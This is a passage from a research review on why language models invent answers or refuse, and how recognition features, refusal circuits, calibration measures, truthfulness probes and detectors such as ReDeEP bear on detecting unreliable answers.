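The labels measure recall, although the researchers interpret the features as recognition. The two mostly go together in this dataset because the researchers dropped names about which the model got only one fact right. But a model can recognize Marie Curie's name without recalling her childhood street, and the way the features were selected provides little evidence about what they do in such cases. Ferrando and colleagues also acknowledge that lucky guesses and failed recall may have put some names in the wrong group.

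### Steering towards refusal or invention

To test whether the features affect refusal, they asked the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown names and steered it by

x_new = x + α·d,

where x is the residual stream vector, d the feature's direction and α the strength. They did this at the last token of the name and at the tokens that close the user's message.

Without steering, the model refused some of the questions. Adding the unknown-name direction raised refusals to almost 100% for all four types of name, and even made the model refuse a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the known-name direction reduced refusals only slightly. In one case, the model originally declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, but invented an answer after this steering.

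With α between 400 and 550, the added vector was about twice as long as the model's own vector at that point, so the near-total refusal may exaggerate what the feature does in ordinary use. The researchers also tested ten random features at the same strength, to guard against the possibility that any vector this large would cause refusals. In another test, they altered every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream so that none could write along the unknown-name direction, and refusals fell sharply. Because this test added no large vector, it is better evidence that the model normally uses the direction when it refuses. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

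The autoencoders came from the base model, which had not been trained to act as an assistant, yet their features affected whether the chat model refused. Refusal training therefore seems to have used a signal that already existed in the base model.

The signal also affects recall. In Gemma 2 2B, two of the heads that move a subject's attributes to the last position attended more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-name direction reduced this attention even when the name was known, and adding the known-name direction increased it. If the known-name signal is active for a name the model has learned little about, these heads may draw strongly on a vector that doesn't contain the fact. That would help explain why the model invents a plausible answer, though the attention experiment did not test this directly.

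A model that has such a signal may still report its knowledge badly. When researchers asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew a given name, it tended towards "yes" even for unknown names, and steering with the known-name feature slightly strengthened that tendency.

### A refusal that recognition switches off

Work by Lindsey and colleagues on Claude 3.5 Haiku suggests how the signal and refusal are connected. Outside the chat format of user messages and assistant replies, the model wrote "Pickleball" to complete a sentence about which sport Michael Batkin plays. Batkin is an unknown name, but training on ordinary text encourages a guess because such a sentence normally ends with a sport. When a user asked the same question in the chat format, the model apologised and said it could find no record of him.

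Features that are active in almost any exchange with the assistant activated a group of "can't answer" features, and features for unfamiliar names strengthened that group. On this account, the model refuses by default and answers only if something turns the refusal off. For Michael Jordan, features representing a known name or a known answer turned it off, and the model replied "Basketball".

The researchers tested the account by changing the features:

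- Activating the known-answer features in the Batkin prompt weakened the "can't answer" features, and the model named an apparently random sport, in one case chess.
- Suppressing the known-answer features in the Jordan prompt sometimes led to words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".
- Activating the unfamiliar-name features in the Jordan prompt did not cause a refusal, which the account had not predicted.

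The same circuit can produce a false answer. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher and one of the study's authors, it said it couldn't name one with confidence. Some of the known-name and known-answer features from the Jordan prompt were also active for Karpathy, though more weakly. When the researchers substantially suppressed these features, the "can't answer" features became stronger and the model eventually refused.

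Suppose, with invented numbers, that the default signal gives an apology a score of 4 and the best available answer has a score of 3. Batson's name leaves the apology at 4, so the model declines to answer. Karpathy's name lowers the apology's score to 2, so the model answers, although nothing has made the answer more reliable. The model then uses what it knows about his field to produce a plausible title.

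This is the most direct evidence that a familiar name can lead to a false answer given without hedging, but it comes from one question about one researcher. This interpretation also assumes that the model had none of Karpathy's papers to recall. If it had learned one and named the famous paper anyway, the error would be a wrong association, and the refusal circuit would have been correctly inactive. The interventions had to be well above the features' normal activity to work, so Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

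### Small models that answer by default

In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) found a different default in Qwen3-1.7B. The study introduces ConfabQA, 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. Some cover well-known topics, some cover obscure ones, and most concern events after the model's training data ended. The model answered without any supporting text.

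| Type of question | Number | Correct | Refused | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 143 | 62.2% | 0% | 37.8% |
| Obscure | 153 | 33.3% | 0% | 66.7% |
| After the training data | 488 | 19.5% | 30.1% | 50.4% |
| All | 784 | 30.0% | 18.8% | 51.3% |

Qwen3-1.7B never refused a question about events before the cutoff, even though it got more than half of them wrong. When asked who won the Academy Award for best actor at the 1968 ceremony, it named the wrong man without hedging; the correct answer was Rod Steiger. Nearly all the questions about later events mention a year, and the year seems to be the cue that made refusal possible. So in this model, there was no refusal on the older questions for a familiar name to suppress.

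Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, which are similar in size to Qwen, had almost the same overall accuracy, at 30 to 32%, but refused at different rates. Of the later questions that each model failed to answer correctly, Llama refused 475 of 487 and Qwen refused 147 of 393, with Gemma in between. On PopQA, Llama refused 62.9% of questions and Qwen 1.7%. A closed-book error rate therefore depends heavily on whether a model declines when it lacks the answer, and rates for models this small are not reliable estimates of the rates for current frontier models.

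#### Does the internal state reveal more than the question?

Each of Kazei's probes read the model's internal state just before the first token of the reply. For questions that the model failed to answer correctly, the probe predicted whether the model would refuse or give a wrong answer. A probe might predict refusal only because the internal state encodes the question, including its year. Kazei therefore compared each probe with classifiers that saw no internal state and instead used the question's words, simple properties such as its length, and its subject and difficulty category.

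The probe beat the strongest prompt-only classifier by 7.4 percentage points in Qwen and 16.3 in Gemma. In Llama the margin was only 2.2 points, which was within the variation between test splits. Llama refused almost every question about later events that it couldn't answer, so the wording alone probably predicted most refusals there. On PopQA and TriviaQA, where the date is less predictive, Llama's margins were 18.4 and 25.4 points. Qwen's margin rose to 9.6 points on questions about later events alone, so the year in the question doesn't explain the whole signal.

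These margins support one claim of the default-refusal account, that a model's internal state contains a signal about whether it will refuse. They don't show that recognising a name controls that signal, because ConfabQA sorts questions by date and difficulty and doesn't test whether the model recognised the person or film.

#### Opening like a refusal

Kazei then pushed the state towards refusal once, before the first token. The table shows the effect on 30 later questions Qwen had answered wrongly and 30 questions it had answered correctly. The size of the push is given relative to the length of the model's own vector.

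| Push | Wrong answers: now open like a refusal | Wrong answers: now full refusals | Correct answers: still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 50% | 13% | 87% |
| 0.9 | 97% | 30% | 57% |
| 1.8 | 100% | 30% | 53% |

Qwen's refusals nearly always begin "As of my knowledge cutoff", and pushing the model's internal state along the direction reliably produced such an opening. In about two-thirds of cases, the model then answered anyway. Making the model start with those words, without changing its internal state, also led to a full refusal about one time in three. The direction therefore seems to control how the reply begins, while the rest depends on how the model normally continues from that opening.

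Pushing in the opposite direction by 1.2 times the vector's length turned 77% of refusals into wrong answers, while 93% of correct answers stayed correct. Removing a refusal did not reveal a suppressed correct answer.

The difference between starting to refuse and refusing fully also matters for the earlier steering results. Ferrando and colleagues counted refusals by searching replies for typical phrases, so they could have counted a reply that apologized and then gave an answer. In the same model, Gemma 2 2B, Kazei got full refusals on 87% of wrong answers, but only with a push many times the length of the model's vector. With pushes of 0.31 and 0.92 times the vector's length, the rates were 30% and 40%, compared with 3 to 20% for random directions. The two studies changed different layers and positions, so their figures are not directly comparable, but Kazei's moderate pushes produced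 fewer full refusals than the large one.

#### No separate mark for a wrong answer

Kazei searched 32,768 sparse autoencoder features in Qwen and found one that was active before every refusal, but also before 49% of wrong answers. Its direction promotes the opening word "As". The search found no comparable feature for wrong answers, though one might exist if they came from a distinct internal state. The features most associated with wrong answers reflected topic, phrasing or the format of an attempt to answer. The study concludes that the model attempts an answer by default, and that the attempt goes wrong when the fact is missing.

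The search covered one autoencoder at one layer, and that autoencoder reconstructed only about half of the variation in the states. A mark for wrong answers could be in the other half, or spread over many features.

Kazei presents the result as the reverse of the default in both Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma 2. The contrast is fair for Claude but less clear for Gemma. The unmodified Gemma refused only some questions about unknown names, and it refused often when the experimenters added a signal for unfamiliarity, so it might equally well answer by default and refuse when it detects an unknown name. Llama 3.2 3B behaves as the default-refusal account predicts on later events, but it would behave the same way if recent dates triggered its refusals.

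Nobody systematically checked ConfabQA's answer key before the experiments. A later automated audit of 400 later-event questions flagged 22 with wrong answers or false premises and 43 as ambiguous. Qwen3-1.7B also graded its own replies, but a stricter grader with web access agreed with it fairly well, and the Qwen probe margins stayed positive under the stricter grades. Kazei, the paper's sole author, plans to release a cleaned dataset and rerun the analyses on it. Errors in the key can cause a correct answer to be marked wrong, but they can't change whether a reply counts as a refusal, so the contrast between Llama and Qwen is more reliable than the accuracy figures.

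### An early push to answer and a late correction

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, compared the strength of answering and refusing layer by layer in ten instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used questions with no definite answer, passages that didn't contain the answer, and multi-step questions with a supporting document removed, each alongside answerable questions. Their measure is the margin

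Δ = z_c − z_a,

where z_a is the highest logit among tokens that begin a refusal, such as the start of "I don't know", and z_c is the highest logit among all other tokens. A positive margin means that the model is about to answer. The sign agreed with what the model went on to write in 97.6% of cases.

On average, the margin was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, from 11% for Qwen-3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma-3 4B. Most of these questions came with a passage, so the 27% is not a closed-book error rate. Margins were generally lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, which shows that the models had some information about the difference even when they answered.

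Each attention head and MLP layer adds to the margin or subtracts from it, so the researchers could track the total through the network. The margin rose until about 80% of the way through, whether the model answered or refused, and then fell sharply in the cases that ended in refusal. This pattern doesn't seem to fit the idea that refusal is present from the start and recognition removes it.

The two accounts may still be compatible. The calculation measures only each component's direct contribution to the output words. A "can't answer" feature in the middle of the network could act by influencing later heads, in which case its effect would appear only at those heads. As with logit lens readings, the late fall may therefore come well after the processing that leads to the refusal has begun.

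Nguyen and colleagues also found a small set of components, 5.2% of the total in the median model, that mattered most for the margin. They describe one group as promoting an answer and another as promoting refusal. Making the refusal group up to three times stronger led the models to answer fewer unanswerable questions (19.7%, down from 29.6%) but refuse more answerable ones (41.5%, up from 32.0%). At 1,000 times the normal strength, the models still answered some unanswerable questions.

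The group names oversimplify what the components do, however. Removing the components that supposedly promote an answer turned 31.7% of refusals into answers and only 3.4% of answers into refusals. The researchers had sorted components by whether their contribution differed between answerable and unanswerable questions, not by whether they favored answering overall. The "answer" group therefore seems to help the model tell the two kinds of question apart, and without it the model answers too readily.

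None of this directly tests the Karpathy error, because that question had a true answer and Nguyen and colleagues leave out wrong answers to answerable questions. But their results show that a model can have evidence against answering and still answer because the correction is too weak.

### The wrong fact, recalled in the usual way

A familiar name can also lead a model to recall the wrong fact. Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago" in training text, so a model may say that he was born there. It would be using an association that gives the right answer to other questions about him, rather than guessing to fill a gap in its knowledge.

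In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) tried to separate errors of this kind from those caused by missing knowledge. They gave Llama-2, Pythia and GPT-J tens of thousands of factual sentences to complete. For each error, they applied the logit lens to the MLP outputs at the last token of the subject's name. If the true answer ranked in the top 1% of the vocabulary in at least one layer, they concluded that the model had retrieved it but failed to select it. Otherwise, they attributed the error to missing knowledge.

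| Model | Errors from missing knowledge | Errors from failed selection |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 (7 billion parameters) | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| Pythia (6.9 billion) | 30.2% | 69.8% |
| GPT-J (6 billion) | 67.3% | 32.7% |

In the selection errors, the subject was more strongly associated with the false answer (1.69 on average) than with the true one (1.17). The same was true in the missing-knowledge group, but both associations were weaker (0.81 and 0.47). The measure compares the input vectors for the words, before any layer has processed them, so it is only a rough guide to what the model has learned about the subject.

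Patching supports the division between missing-knowledge errors and selection errors. The researchers added noise to the subject until the model preferred the true answer, then used internal values from the runs with and without noise to find which components had caused the error. Early MLP layers mattered most in missing-knowledge errors, and late attention layers in selection errors. The noise left 86% of missing-knowledge errors in place, compared with 45% of selection errors, which fits the idea that the model was closer to preferring the true answer when selection failed.

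The top 1% is a generous test, however. In Llama-2 it includes 320 tokens, so a true answer ranked 300th would pass even though the model has hardly recalled it. The study is also unclear about confidence. According to its text, the models were less certain when knowledge was missing, but in its table those errors have the lower uncertainty, 4.54 against 4.76.

#### Errors that look like recall

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, tested whether an error relied on the name by blocking later positions from attending to it and measuring how much the model's answer distribution changed. If the distribution changed more than it did for the average correct answer, they called the error associated. An example would be a model saying that Obama was born in Chicago. If it changed less, they called the error unassociated, as when a model gives "Portland"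 as the birthplace of an unfamiliar Brenda Johnston.

Llama-3-8B answered 3,506 of 12,293 questions correctly. Only 16% of its errors were classed as associated, while 77.9% of Llama-2's were classed as selection errors. Much of this difference must come from the definitions. The causal test for associated errors is strict, because its threshold is the average for correct answers and some correct answers would fail it. The test for selection errors requires only a place in the top 1% of the vocabulary, which is easy to reach. The share of errors caused by a wrong association is therefore unsettled.

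Llama-3-8B made fewer errors on popular subjects, but a larger share of those errors were associated ones. For the least popular subjects, measured by Wikipedia page views, 5% of its answers were correct, 1% were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. For the most popular subjects, the figures were 52%, 14% and 34%. Associated errors therefore rose from about 1% of all errors to 29%.

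These errors resembled correct recall inside the network. Disturbing the vectors at the subject or at the last position had similar effects on both. The attention test used for sorting did not guarantee this similarity. In both cases the model also concentrated its probability on a few answers, so an associated error is confident in having a high probability as well as in being stated without hedges. As a result, internal signals are poor at distinguishing these errors from correct answers.

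The resemblance makes refusal hard to teach. Cheang and colleagues trained the model to refuse questions on which it had made unassociated errors and to keep answering those it had got right. On new questions, it refused 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors but only 28% of those that had led to associated errors, about the same as the 29.5% it refused among questions it had previously answered correctly. Training it on associated errors instead raised the refusal rate for those errors to only 33%.

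This explanation competes with the misfire account for some errors and complements it for others. In a misfire, recognizing the name switches off refusal, and the model fills a gap in its knowledge with something plausible. In an associated error, the model links the name to a specific wrong answer, and a circuit that checks only whether the name is known would not block that answer. The Karpathy case could involve both mechanisms.

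### When guessing scores better than refusing

The strength of a default refusal also depends on what training rewards. Training and evaluation tend to reward guessing, according to a 2026 *Nature* article by Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang that Nguyen and colleagues cite. A test that counts only correct answers gives a refusal the same score as a false answer.

Suppose a model can reliably answer 60 of 100 questions and has a one in ten chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it declines to answer the other 40, it scores 60. If it guesses, on average it scores 64 and gives 36 false answers. Developers who choose between models by this score would prefer the one that guesses.

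A penalty for false answers changes the incentive. With the 1-point penalty used earlier, a model should answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. For a penalty of k points, answering has an expected score of p − k(1 − p), where p is the chance of being right, so it pays when

p > k / (1 + k).

When wrong answers carry no penalty, the model should answer if it has any chance of being right. With a penalty of 9 points, it should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right.

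A familiar name may strengthen the incentive to guess, because knowing a person's field makes a guess about them more likely to be right. But the incentive alone doesn't explain why Claude named a paper for Karpathy and declined to name one for Batson. Claude must have processed the two names differently, and recognition is a plausible difference. If so, rewards during training would affect how much recognition Claude needs before it answers.

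Differences between models are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it. Kazei notes that Llama 3 was trained to refuse questions it had answered confidently and wrongly, and finds nothing similar in the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma. However, Ferrando and colleagues quote the Gemma 2 report as saying that its developers added data to encourage refusals and reduce false answers, so Gemma did receive some training of this kind, though the procedure may have differed. More capable models still have this problem. Nguyen and colleagues cite evaluations from 2025 and 2026 in which even frontier models failed to abstain reliably, and neither greater size nor longer reasoning reliably helped.

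## Can confidence or internal signals show that an answer is unreliable?

Cheang and colleagues found that when a familiar name leads a model to a wrong association, the error can look like correct recall inside the network. Someone who can't check the answer could look at the model's confidence, but "confidence" can refer to four different measurements, which may give conflicting results for the same answer.

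| Kind of confidence | How to measure it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Read the probability of the answer's first token, or of all its tokens | "Warsaw" and "It is Warsaw" share the probability, although they mean the same |
| Agreement | Ask several times with random sampling and count how often the answers match | The model can repeat the same error every time |
| Stated confidence | Ask the model for a figure, such as 90% | The figure is generated text, like the answer |
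| Assertive tone | Look for words such as "certainly" or "I think" | The tone may be a habit of style |

Semantic entropy combines the first two by grouping sampled answers by meaning and measuring how widely the probability is spread over the groups. If six of ten samples are "Warsaw" and four are "It is Warsaw", there is one group and the entropy is zero. If five are "Warsaw" and five are "London", the entropy is ln 2, or about 0.69.

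Tone is the weakest guide of the four. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that strongly worded answers to exam questions were wrong 15% of the time for GPT-4o, 39% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 49% for the 8-billion version. Part of the difference arises because weaker models make more errors in any tone. But the Llama models were about equally accurate whether they worded an answer strongly or weakly, so their tone revealed almost nothing about whether the answer was correct.

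### One hundred answers at 90% confidence

A model is calibrated if its answers are right as often as its confidence implies. If it gives 100 answers, each with 90% confidence, 90 should be right. If only 60 are right, its confidence is 30 percentage points too high. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) measures overconfidence this way, as average confidence minus accuracy.

An average can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose the model also gives 100 answers with 50% confidence and 80 of them are right. Over all 200 answers, both average confidence and accuracy are 70%, so the overconfidence is zero, although neither group is calibrated. The expected calibration error avoids this by sorting answers into bins by confidence and averaging the size of the gap:

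ECE = Σ_m (n_m / N) · |accuracy_m − confidence_m|,

where n_m is the number of answers in bin m and N is the total. Here it is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.30.

Even perfect calibration may not help a user find the errors. In the first example, 90 of the 100 answers are right, but all have the same confidence, so confidence doesn't distinguish the ten wrong ones. A second measure, the area under the ROC curve (AUC), is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Here every pair is a tie, so the AUC is 0.5, no better than chance. If the model gave 95% confidence to every right answer and 90% to every wrong one, the AUC would be 1, but its confidence in the wrong answers would be far too high.

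Stated confidence often ranks answers better than it estimates their chance of being right. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found this for agents, models that carry out tasks in several steps. The agents' confidence consistently exceeded their success rate, so it needed recalibration before it could be read as a probability. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* likewise found that confidence rose with accuracy, but that overconfidence grew as the questions got harder, which is when a warning would be most useful.

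### Why a false answer can have a high probability

Nothing in the calculation of a token's probability checks whether the resulting sentence is true.

A model can give the same probability to a falsehood copied from the prompt, a falsehood learned in training, and a true answer. Suppose a passage says that London is the capital of Poland, and copying and recall together put London 3 logits ahead of Warsaw. If the two cities share all the probability, London gets 95%. Now suppose there is no passage, but the model has learned a false association between Barack Obama and Chicago, which puts Chicago 3 logits ahead of Honolulu as his birthplace. Chicago also gets 95%, as would a true answer with the same lead.

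Asking the model again doesn't help much. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent when 15 random samples all have the same meaning as the model's most likely answer, which is wrong. The samples use a temperature of 0.5, which doubles the differences between logits. London's lead of 3 becomes 6, which raises its probability to 99.75%. The chance that all 15 samples are London is 0.9975¹⁵, or about 96%. A check based on agreement would rate this answer as highly reliable.

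A user who knows that an answer came from a passage can check the passage, but a falsehood in the weights has no source to check. A high closed-book probability isn't a dependable defence against false passages. *ClashEval* found that models with a high probability on their closed-book answer followed false passages only moderately less often.

### Certain errors on questions the model can answer

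Models can also be highly certain of a wrong answer to a question they are able to answer correctly. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* using factual questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. They selected questions that a model answered correctly six times, once with its most likely answer and five times with random sampling. They then asked the same questions again after one of two introductions. In one, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, two students, Alice and Bob, take a difficult test, and Bob answers.

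For each new error, they measured the probability of the first answer token, its lead over the second most likely token, and the semantic entropy. They called an error certain if it passed the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. They set this threshold using equal numbers of right and wrong answers, which made it stricter than the natural proportions would have.

On questions a model had shown it could answer, 10 to 40% of its errors were made with certainty, depending on the model, the questions and the measure. The models had 7 to 27 billion parameters, and the largest was no less prone to such errors than a smaller model from the same family.

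Instruction tuning made high-confidence errors more common. With the child's introduction, about 20% of the base Mistral model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-tuned version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9.

The story about Alice and Bob may exaggerate the problem. It describes Bob as the weaker student, who needs only half the marks to pass, so a model continuing the story might give a wrong answer because one fits the text. The child's introduction contains no such hint, but it also produced high-certainty errors, many of them on the same questions. This overlap shows that the errors are not just noise in the measurements. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, 27% of the questions that produced a high-certainty error under either introduction did so under both, compared with about 4% for random sets of errors of the same size.

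Simhi and colleagues also tested methods that withhold an answer when certainty is low. All of them let many errors through, and the method based on agreement between samples did worst. A stricter threshold would catch more errors but also reject more correct answers, because models gave many correct answers with low certainty.

A follow-up, *HACK* by Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), sorts errors by whether the model can give the right answer and whether it is certain of the wrong one. Falsehoods learned in training fall in the group where the model is certain and lacks the right answer. Steering reduced errors by up to 22% when the model had the right answer, but by less than 8% when it did not. A warning based only on certainty would not distinguish between these two cases.

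### Passages that change confidence but not accuracy

Retrieved passages can distort the confidence a model states. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, asked four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to answer questions from three retrieved passages and to state their confidence as a percentage. Averaged over four datasets, each model had a calibration error above 0.4 with either of two search methods. The error ranged from 0.17 to 0.27 on StrategyQA and from 0.57 to 0.76 on Bamboogle. StrategyQA's questions are yes-or-no, so even a model that guesses is right about half the time, which limits how overconfident it can be.

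To find out which passages caused the problem, the researchers gave two of the models a correct passage, either alone or with two unhelpful ones.

| Added to the correct passage | Stated confidence | Ability to rank right above wrong (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Two passages supporting a false answer | About the same | Fell by 9.1% and 16.1% |
| Two passages on the topic but without the answer | Rose | Fell by 4.6% and 10.7% |
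| Two unrelated passages | Rose | Fell by 8.6% and 15.7% |

In the first row, the models chose an answer even when the prompt contained contradictory passages, and they stated about as much confidence as when they had only the correct passage. Calibration error rose by 31.6% in one model and 35.1% in the other. In the other two rows, extra text made the models more confident even though it added no evidence.

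*Reasoning Shift* (2026) tested whether additional context changes a model's confidence only by changing its reasoning. It gave a model the same partial reasoning with and without the context, and the model stated higher confidence on average when the context was present. Since the reasoning was identical, the context must have affected the confidence directly.

Unhelpful text does not always raise confidence. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) found that when all ten passages were unhelpful, confidence became more spread out, but calibration error still rose. Accuracy fell even on questions the models could answer well without passages. These results are compatible with those of Liu and colleagues, whose controlled tests always included the correct passage.

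### Equal estimates that respond differently to new evidence

Confidence in a current answer also doesn't show how easily new evidence will change it. With one head in two tosses of a coin, or twenty in forty, the best estimate for the next toss is 50%. The difference appears after sixteen more tosses with four heads. For an observer who starts with no preference, the chance of heads after k heads in n tosses is

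p = (k + 1) / (n + 2).

The two estimates were equal at first, but the first falls to 6/20, or 30%, while the second falls only to 25/58, or 43%, because it was based on forty tosses rather than two.

In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) call a model's current estimate the content of a belief. They define the belief's weight as the number of new observations it is worth. These terms imply no more about a mind than "prior belief" does. The researchers gave nine open models of 8 to 397 billion parameters the results of 64 coin tosses, either written out one by one or summarised as counts of heads and tails. Both forms contain the same evidence about the coin, so an ideal observer would give each a weight of 64.

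The most direct test used cases where a model's estimates from the summary and the full record were within 0.02 of each other. The researchers then added the same sixteen tosses to both. In four of the six models tested this way, the estimate from the summary moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the one from the full record. In Qwen3.8-27B, the estimate from the full record moved 2.5 times as far as the one from the summary. Only Qwen3-32B changed both estimates by the same amount, and only for one of two ways of asking the question.

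To measure weight, they fitted each new estimate to

new estimate = c + a·π + S·κ,

where π is the share of heads in the old evidence and κ the share in the m new tosses. The slope a shows how much of the old estimate remains and S how much the new tosses contribute, so the weight is w = m·a/S. Across the nine models, 64 tosses were worth 20 to 53 as a record and 9 to 151 as a summary. The largest model was no closer to 64 than the smallest.

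Li and colleagues propose that the models reconstruct the weight of the evidence from the text each time instead of keeping a count. Two further results fit this proposal. When three of the models reasoned first and wrote the counts into their text, the weight was 58 to 67 in either form. When the researchers steered two 8-billion-parameter models to a new estimate, sixteen tosses removed most of it, whereas a neutral passage of the same length left it in place. A steered estimate has no supporting text from which a model could reconstruct a weight. In Qwen3.8-27B, however, the steered estimate lasted about as well as an ordinary one.

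Recent commercial models also differed. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave the summary and the record each a weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the record. Opus 5.5 always reasons before it answers, which may explain its result.

All of this concerns coin tosses, where the right weight is known exactly. Nobody has measured the weight of "Warsaw" in the same way, although Du and colleagues' susceptibility score also measures how far context can move an answer. Still, the result shows that two equal probabilities do not always hold up equally well against the next passage.

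### Two places to look for evidence of truth

If a model's output is a poor guide to whether its answer is reliable, its internal state might be a better one. A probe can learn to separate true from false answers using the model's internal vectors at the answer's tokens. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) investigated where the probe's information comes from. They tested 12 models on four sets of questions, without supporting passages. One example asks for the capital of South Carolina (Columbia).

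They stopped later positions from attending to the key words of the question, here "South Carolina" and "capital", and checked whether this changed the probe's prediction about the answer. They called the signal question-anchored if the prediction changed, because it depended on information from the question, and answer-anchored if the prediction stayed the same.

This knockout test defines the two groups, so it can't also confirm that they differ in other ways. Luo and colleagues therefore ran two more tests:

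- In token patching, they replaced the subject of a correctly answered question with the subject of another question, so that the answer no longer fitted. The probe changed its verdict far more often in the question-anchored group. Replacing random words had much less effect.
- In the answer-only test, they removed the question and ran the model on its answer alone. The probe's output changed a great deal for question-anchored cases and hardly at all for answer-anchored ones.

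Both tests also disturb the link to the question, so they are not fully independent of the first. But they show that the grouping reflects more than a side effect of blocking attention, and that an answer can contain evidence about its own truth. For instance, a probe might respond to signs of guessing in how the model represents the words it wrote.

Question-anchored signals were more common for well-known subjects, and answer-anchored signals for rare ones. Models also answered more accurately in question-anchored cases. Luo and colleagues conclude that models use the link between question and answer when they have the relevant knowledge, and patterns in the answer when they do not. However, part of the accuracy difference could come from how the cases were sorted. If blocking the question pushes the probe mostly towards one verdict, most of the cases that flip will have started with the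 other verdict.

There was no passage to copy from, so both groups consist of answers from the weights, and the division between them is different from memory versus prompt. The question is part of the prompt, but in the question-anchored group it helps the probe judge the answer rather than supplying it. If a model copied "London" from a passage, evidence that London is wrong might lie in the answer's relation to the question, in the answer's own vectors, or in neither.

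A second probe could tell from the unaltered internal state which group a case belonged to, with an AUC of 75 to 93 on a scale where 50 is chance. Luo and colleagues call this self-awareness, but it shows only that the information is present. They used it to build two detectors. One trains a separate probe for each group and combines their verdicts,

p = π·p_Q + (1 − π)·p_A,

where π is the estimated chance that the case is question-anchored. The other changes how strongly the answer attends to the question before the probe reads the state. The table gives the AUC for Llama-3-8B.

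| Detector | PopQA | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own estimate that its answer is true | 55.9 | 49.9 | 52.1 | 53.3 |
| Lowest token score in the answer | 85.4 | 70.9 | 61.3 | 56.5 |
| One ordinary probe | 88.7 | 77.6 | 82.2 | 70.2 |
| Two probes, combined | 92.1 | 81.2 | 85.5 | 74.6 |
| Adjusted attention | 94.0 | 83.1 | 87.8 | 79.1 |

The paper claims a gain of up to 10%. In its main comparison, which also includes Mistral-7B, adjusting attention improved on the ordinary probe by 2.6 to 8.9 points. Choosing between the two probes at random did worse than using a single probe, so the distinction between groups contributed to the gain from using two. That comparison doesn't include a question-only classifier of the kind Kazei used for ConfabQA, so some of each probe's success may come from recognising hard questions or rare subjects.

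### Scoring the passage and the weights separately

Unlike the probes of Luo and colleagues, *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) was built for answers based on a passage. It is meant to detect statements that contradict an accurate passage or go beyond it, and it gives each word of the answer two scores.

The external context score uses attention heads that tend to copy. For each head, it takes the 10% of passage tokens that receive the most attention, averages their vectors from the last layer into a vector e, and compares e with the vector x of the word the model is writing:

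E = (e · x) / (|e| |x|).

The score is high when the written word is close in meaning to what the head attended to. The parametric knowledge score uses the logit lens to read the model's prediction before and after an MLP layer, and measures how different the two distributions are:

P = JSD(q_before ‖ q_after).

JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the layer changes nothing. The detector then adds the second score over selected late layers and subtracts the first over selected heads:

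risk = Σ α·P − Σ β·E,

with positive weights α and β fitted to labelled examples. An answer looks risky when MLP layers change the prediction a lot and the words have little to do with the attended text. A second version compares whole segments of the answer and passage instead of single words.

Sun and colleagues found that in Llama-2-7B, 1,006 of 1,024 attention heads had a higher average context score for truthful answers than for false ones, and late MLP layers had a higher knowledge score for false answers. They also found that the heads had usually attended to the right text, but the model lost the information while writing.

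The table compares the AUC of the segment version with that of the best competing detector.

| Model | RAGTruth: ReDeEP | RAGTruth: best other | Dolly: ReDeEP | Dolly: best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.746 | 0.729 | 0.795 | 0.711 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.824 | 0.809 | 0.842 | 0.721 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.729 | 0.709 | 0.735 | 0.704 |

ReDeEP did best in every case, but on RAGTruth, a set of hand-labelled answers and summaries, its lead was at most 2 points. An AUC of 0.73 also means it ranks a truthful answer as riskier than a false one about a quarter of the time. *SEReDeEP* (2025) adds semantic entropy to ReDeEP's two scores.

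The scores measure less than their names suggest. The knowledge score measures how much an MLP layer changes the prediction, but the layer may be processing the passage rather than drawing on stored knowledge. To test the components' causal role, Sun and colleagues added noise to the copying heads' attention and amplified the late MLP layers. Both changes reduced the probability of truthful answers more than the same changes elsewhere in the network. This shows that the components affect truthful answers, but not that the scores cleanly separate stored knowledge from the passage.

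ReDeEP also relies on the passage being right. If the passage calls London the capital of Poland and the model copies "London", the context score should be high and the risk low. If the model correctly answers "Warsaw" instead, the method may flag the answer.

### Do detectors work on other datasets and models?

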